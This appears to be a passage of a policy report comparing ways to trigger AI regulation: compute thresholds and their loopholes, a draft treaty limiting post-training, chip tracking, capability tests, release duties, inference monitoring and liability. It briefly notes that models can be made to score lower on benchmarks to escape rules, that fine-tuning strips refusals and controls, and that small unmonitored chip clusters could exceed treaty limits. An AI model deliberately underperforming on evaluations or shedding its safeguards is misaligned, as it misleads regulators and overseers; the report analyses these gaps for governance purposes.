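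California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, so extending the law to smaller developers would require a new vote in the legislature.

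## Proposals to repair or replace compute thresholds

Lawmakers could repair compute thresholds by counting more kinds of compute, raising the threshold as the largest models grow, or lowering it enough to cover small training runs. They could also choose a different trigger, such as a model's test results, a company's size, the publication of weights or the harm an agent causes. Most of the repairs would affect companies that spend as much as Cursor did on Composer, but covering a team that trains an agent for a few hundred dollars would require a different trigger.

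### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. It argues that regulators can use compute to identify models that need a closer look, but should choose safety measures based on tests of each model. European law already uses user numbers in a similar way, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

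Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually brings more abilities and, in turn, more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They prefer compute for practical reasons. Developers know it in advance, and a cloud company can check how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Compute thresholds are also hard to cheat. A developer can deliberately lower a model's benchmark score while leaving its real abilities almost intact, but cutting compute generally produces a weaker model. Bommasani and colleagues likewise describe any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure.

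Heim and Koessler advise regulators to count only pre-training compute, not fine-tuning, partly because the research linking compute to performance deals with pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model. Measuring compute again for every modified version would also burden many downstream developers.

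This advice works for the small projects. Training the mathematics agent added about 1/26,000 of its base model's compute, so leaving it out barely changes the total. But Cursor added roughly three times the base model's compute to make Composer 2, probably most of it in reinforcement learning. A count that stops at pre-training could leave out most of Composer 2's compute and put the model below $10^{25}$ FLOP.

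Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could build a safety margin of about a factor of ten into compute thresholds, to allow for future improvements that the thresholds don't count. They note that post-training methods can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A tenfold margin would lower the European systemic-risk threshold to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Even Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model, which small teams fine-tune on a few rented chips, is above that.

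### Where a compute figure misleads

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Each of their three objections applies to cheap agents in a different way.

They first argue that some training improves a model far more per FLOP than other training. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. They estimate that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

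Cheap agentic training is an extreme case of this. The finance agent roughly doubled its score on its own benchmark for under $500. But the small projects produced narrow gains, which built on abilities the base model already had. A regulator worried about generally powerful models can therefore ignore such runs with little risk, but one worried about a single dangerous skill, or about refusals that disappear during training, cannot detect either from the compute total.

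The second objection concerns compute that contributes to a model but is used outside its training run. For example, a student model can learn from a stronger teacher. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. SERA learned from Z.ai's far more expensive models in a similar way.

Leaving out the compute used to score rollouts is a less serious omission. Epoch AI's collaborators say current rules don't capture the training and running of reward models, but at least one developer counts some of it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models trained partly for legal work, applies the EU's hardware formula and includes 32 chips used only to run a judging model during reinforcement learning. The omission hardly matters for small teams. A simple program is enough to check the mathematics agent's answers.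 The finance agent used other language models as judges, but they would have needed about 400 times as much compute as its training to bring the total to even $10^{23}$ FLOP.

The third objection is that tools add abilities after training. A model's training compute is the same whether it can only write text or can also run commands and search the web. This objection is the hardest of the three to answer for agents, because an agent is by definition a model with tools. A small team can connect a downloaded model to a web browser or a security scanner without any training, which would not change any count of training compute.

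The 2025 writers did not give up on compute, because they expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest training runs. A compute figure can therefore still help to identify which models deserve scrutiny. Heim and Koessler take the same position, and the small projects support it, since the quality of the base model mattered more than the extra training. But a regulator cannot use a compute figure to determine which of many cheap copies of a model has become dangerous.

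*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on compute totals that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Outsiders can estimate Composer's compute total only from percentages that Cursor chose to publish.

### Counting more of the compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose to fix the count instead of the threshold. They worry about a developer whose model is just below the line. If the developer trains a larger model from scratch, the rules apply. If it fine-tunes the existing model on general data, it may get a similar result without any new duties. They suggest a correction for each of four techniques:

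| Technique | Proposed correction | Effect on the small projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | None. SERA's training was about 0.01% |
| Learning from another model | Allow for a saving of up to ten times | Small. SERA's own training would count as $10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Enlarging a trained model before training it further | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76% | None. The teams kept the base model's size |
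| Running the model for longer when people use it | Treat 100 to 1,000 times more computing per task as worth about 100 times more training | Potentially large, but unknown at the time of training |

The 15% figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. General performance is the wrong measure for a custom agent, which can improve greatly at one job while its general abilities stay the same or get worse.

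Lowering the threshold to 15% would still change the result for well-funded modifiers. The $1 million attack on gpt-oss that OpenAI imagined stays below the EU's one-third threshold but would exceed the lower one, which costs about $535,000 to reach at the same chip price.

The correction for longer use is the only one that could bring a cheap agent under the rules, but it is also the least practical. Under the proposed conversion, the 367 attempts per hacking challenge that OpenAI estimated for its retrained model might count as roughly 100 times more training compute, which would put gpt-oss above every threshold now in force. But its developer could not have known in advance how many attempts a user would make.

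### Thresholds that rise with the largest models

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep building larger ones. A relative threshold would instead cover only models close to the largest training run so far, for instance those within a factor of ten of it. (The EU's one-third rule is relative in a different sense, since it compares a modification with its own base model.)

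*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models each kind of threshold would cover:

| Threshold | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $10^{25}$ FLOP | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Fixed at $10^{26}$ FLOP | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Relative to the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | |

The fixed thresholds would also capture more new models each year than the year before. With 165 models, the EU AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit would have between four and five per person. A steady 14 to 16 new models a year would be much easier to manage.

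However, a relative threshold is harder for developers to follow. AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so a developer might not know whether its own model fell within a factor of ten of the largest run. A regulator would have to collect the figures confidentially and announce the threshold, perhaps once a year. Heim and Koessler add that regulators should be free to adjust even an automatic threshold as they learn which models are dangerous.

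A relative threshold also has the same drawback as a higher fixed one. If the largest run reached $10^{27}$ FLOP, the threshold would be $10^{26}$, which would exclude Composer 2.5 and probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. Relative thresholds are therefore a good way to divide a regulator's time among new frontier models, but they slightly worsen coverage of modified open models.

### A treaty that limits post-training

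The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to stop AI from becoming far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition, though the drafters acknowledge that neither country is currently willing to.

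The draft has three limits on training compute:

- Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, give inspectors access to its code and data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, post-training is illegal. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.
- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, all training is illegal.

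The separate limit on post-training is meant to cover open-weight models that have already been released. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using those models, but still possible to stop them from making large modifications.

The draft would enforce these limits by monitoring chips. Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would have to register anything.

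The table uses the earlier compute estimates to apply the draft to training that people have added to existing models. The last column shows how long each run would take at 40% utilisation on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that needs no monitoring.

| Added training | Compute (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly restoring filtered biology knowledge | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ | No oversight | about half an hour |
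| Mathematics agent | $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ | No oversight | 3 hours |
| SERA | $10^{21}$ | No oversight | 2 days |
| DeepSWE | about $10^{22}$ | On the line for monitoring | 18 days |
| A $1 million attack on gpt-oss | $8 \times 10^{23}$ | Illegal | 4 years |
| Composer 2 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Illegal | 90 years |

The draft would have made Composer illegal, since it exceeded the compute limit by a factor of 180, and would also prohibit the expensive attack that OpenAI simulated. But the mathematics run used only 1/1,500 of the compute allowed for post-training and 1/150 of the monitoring threshold. The experiment with filtered biology models would need no permission, even though it is closer to a real danger than either Composer or the mathematics agent.

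There is also a weakness in the middle of the range. Scher and colleagues defend the 16-chip rule by showing that an unmonitored group of that size would need two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, which makes secret training impractical. But the post-training limit is ten times lower. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s reach it in about six months:

$$\frac{10^{23}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

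Under the drafters' assumptions of faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, reaching the post-training limit takes 73 days. A group could therefore exceed the limit within a few months on chips that nobody monitors. The draft also sets its limits per run, and its definitions include no rule for adding up successive runs.

The memory limit does more than the compute limits to subject small runs on very large models to monitoring. Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s, so anyone who wanted to train it, or even run it at a reasonable speed, would need a monitored facility. Inspectors would be present at the facility used for the $18,500 run on Tinker, but they could not veto the run because it is far below $10^{22}$ FLOP.

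### What a lower limit would demand

A limit low enough to cover the mathematics agent would have to apply to single chips. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do the mathematics agent's computation in two days and the biology experiment's in nine hours. Earlier treaty proposals suggested higher limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the mathematics run used about 1/15 of the lowest.

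Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how well different detection methods work as facilities get smaller. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. An automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

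Sales records are more useful for small groups of chips, but they have gaps. By mid-2026, researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 groups of 16.

The analysis is more optimistic about new chips and known ones. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the memory they use, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building and monitor it there. To enforce a very low limit, a government would therefore need a register of every AI chip and some record of every job run on those chips. Even this would leave out ordinary graphics cards in home computers, which the analysis does not cover.

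The limit would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability drops by a factor of three each year. To hold abilities constant, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two and less than one after three. Their draft treaty restricts AI research for this reason. A team could repeat an existing recipe on its own chips, but if it invented a much more efficient training method, as Nvidia did with PivotRL, it might be breaking the treaty even if its training run was tiny.

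In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a wider range for the yearly improvement, from 3 to 60 times. Barnett concludes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and wants governments to act while large chip clusters are still necessary and easy to find.

That argument supports early limits on large training runs. It supports a limit at $10^{19}$ or $10^{20}$ FLOP much less strongly, because nearly everyone below the current limits is doing something harmless. Officials would have to monitor a university's mathematics agent to have a chance of noticing a biology experiment of similar size, and they could not tell the two apart by the amount of compute used.

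### Other possible triggers

Five other triggers do not require counting operations. They differ in who has to act and in whether they apply to a small team that modifies an open model.

| Trigger | Who must act | Does it reach a small modifier? |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a set level of dangerous ability | The developer or an outside tester | Only if someone tests the modified copy |
| A company reaches a certain size or works at the frontier | The whole company | No, except through the company that made the base model |
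| Someone publishes a model or starts offering it | The publisher, and perhaps the hosting website | Yes, unless the team keeps the model private |
| Someone sends requests to a running model | The company that runs it | Yes on a hosted service, no on the team's own computers |
| An agent causes harm or does a regulated job | Whoever caused the harm or put the agent to work | Yes, though often only afterwards |

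Training services such as Tinker could check customers at another point, after a base model is released but before the modified version is used. If a team trains a model on its own chips and doesn't release it, the only trigger in the table that applies is harm or use.

### Capability tests

Tests for dangerous abilities measure what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler want to use compute first, to select which models to test. A law could instead drop the compute stage and use test results alone to determine which models it covers. It would then cover any model that could, for example, guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, however little the model cost to train.

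Rules that depend on test results are hard to apply because somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. Developers also have a reason to avoid thorough testing, since a half-hearted evaluation makes a model look less capable and may exempt it from regulation. And people publish far more fine-tuned models than any regulator could examine.

Much of this problem goes away if the base model's developer does the expensive testing and assumes that others will modify the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Heim and Koessler also recommend fine-tuning a model during evaluation to bring out its full ability, and they think minor variants then need no new tests.

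The proposed exemption for minor variants is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, because a few hundred dollars of ordinary agent training rarely adds any. It is less safe for behaviour, because testing the original model does not show how much later training will weaken its refusals. It would therefore be sensible for the base developer to test for dangerous abilities, and for whoever modifies the model to repeat a short test of refusals and careless actions.

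### Rules for whole companies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawmakers should regulate companies instead of models, because the frontier moves so fast that a definition based on a particular kind of model soon goes out of date, while the companies remain. Government supervision would then be more like the supervision of large banks, where regulators examine an institution's practices as a whole and the risks it creates for the wider system. Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind mention the same option, because it avoids arguments about which compute to count.

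It is uncertain whether Cursor's Composer 2 passed $10^{25}$ FLOP. A rule for large companies that train AI models would have covered Cursor without a compute estimate, because its revenue was high enough.

Such a rule is designed not to cover small teams. It can also produce odd results when companies change hands. Composer would have come under a much larger company's duties on the day SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, although the model had not changed.

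Supporters can reply that small teams get most of their capability from large companies, so regulating those companies also affects what small teams build. A regulator could examine how Alibaba or Moonshot decides whether to release a model, and whether the company tests for later modification. This works only if the regulator has power over the company, and an American or European agency has limited influence over a Chinese developer.

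### Duties at release

Publication is a good time to check a model. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, unlike some other failures, such as a flaw in chip monitoring, which can be repaired. A release rule could require the publisher of any modified model to name the base model, describe the extra training and report the results of a short safety test run before and after that training. A hosting website could add fields for this information to its upload form. Models with strong base abilities could face a longer review with outside testers.

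Such a rule would do nothing about people who mean harm, since they can keep the model to themselves or share it privately. It would also add paperwork for thousands of students and hobbyists whose models are harmless and rarely used.

But the evidence from ordinary agent training suggests that many problems are accidental, and honest developers can fix them once they know about them. For a small model, naming the base model takes a minute, and the test could be optional below a certain number of downloads. The information would also let users find out whether a flaw in the base model affected them, which Cursor's customers could not do at first.

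The longer review for powerful models matters more but is harder to enforce. It would have to apply to the original developer before the weights are released, and a government can impose it only on developers and hosts within its reach.

### Oversight while people use the model

Oversight of inference (running a trained model) would catch abilities that come from tools and repeated attempts as well as from training. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Major commercial providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them, but it may not be reliable enough for law enforcement. Ansari's ratings assume that a large company runs the model.

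Controls on a model no longer hold when someone downloads it and runs it at home. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes any controls inside the model, and that a provider's controls do not apply to a copy on someone else's computer. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. According to Barnett, training a larger model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a government would have to watch far more places to control use than to control training.

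A cloud company that hosts a model can still log requests, filter them with a second model and close accounts, even if a customer has fine-tuned the model to stop refusing. Most users of the largest open models depend on such companies, so this oversight would reach them. It would work less well for small models, because people with something to hide could run them on their own hardware.

Monitoring inference also intrudes on privacy more than checking training does. An official who inspects a training run sees one project, while someone who monitors inference may see what millions of people ask, including medical and legal questions. Ansari considers the law on such monitoring less developed than the technology. A narrower rule could require providers to keep logs and search them only after an incident, though this would help investigators more than potential victims.

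### Liability and rules for particular uses

Liability law and rules for particular uses do not depend on how a model was trained. Heim and Koessler argue that most legal requirements for AI should not depend on compute, and that negligence and criminal law certainly should not. If an agent leaks patients' records, the hospital and its supplier have the same duties whether the training cost $276 or $55 million.

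This suits custom agents because their builders usually know what the agents are for. A team that trains an agent to manage servers can foresee that it might delete files, and can test for this much better than an EU or California regulator who has only a compute figure. Such laws also don't require a register of chips. Barnett notes that a government that relies mainly on liability may not need to monitor training closely, if it accepts much less assurance that nothing will go wrong.

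That lower assurance is a serious drawback when the possible harm is very large. A lawsuit cannot prevent an epidemic, and a two-person start-up could not pay for the damage. It would still be hard to prove whose choices caused the harm or to deter deliberate misuse.

Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem of paying for harm caused by agents in risky jobs, as it does for cars. Insurers could ask for training records and for safety tests from before and after training, which would make it easier to establish the cause of any harm later. They could also charge less for agents with good test results, so a small team would save money by testing. None of this would work for catastrophic misuse, because no realistic policy would cover the losses and the person responsible would not have bought one.
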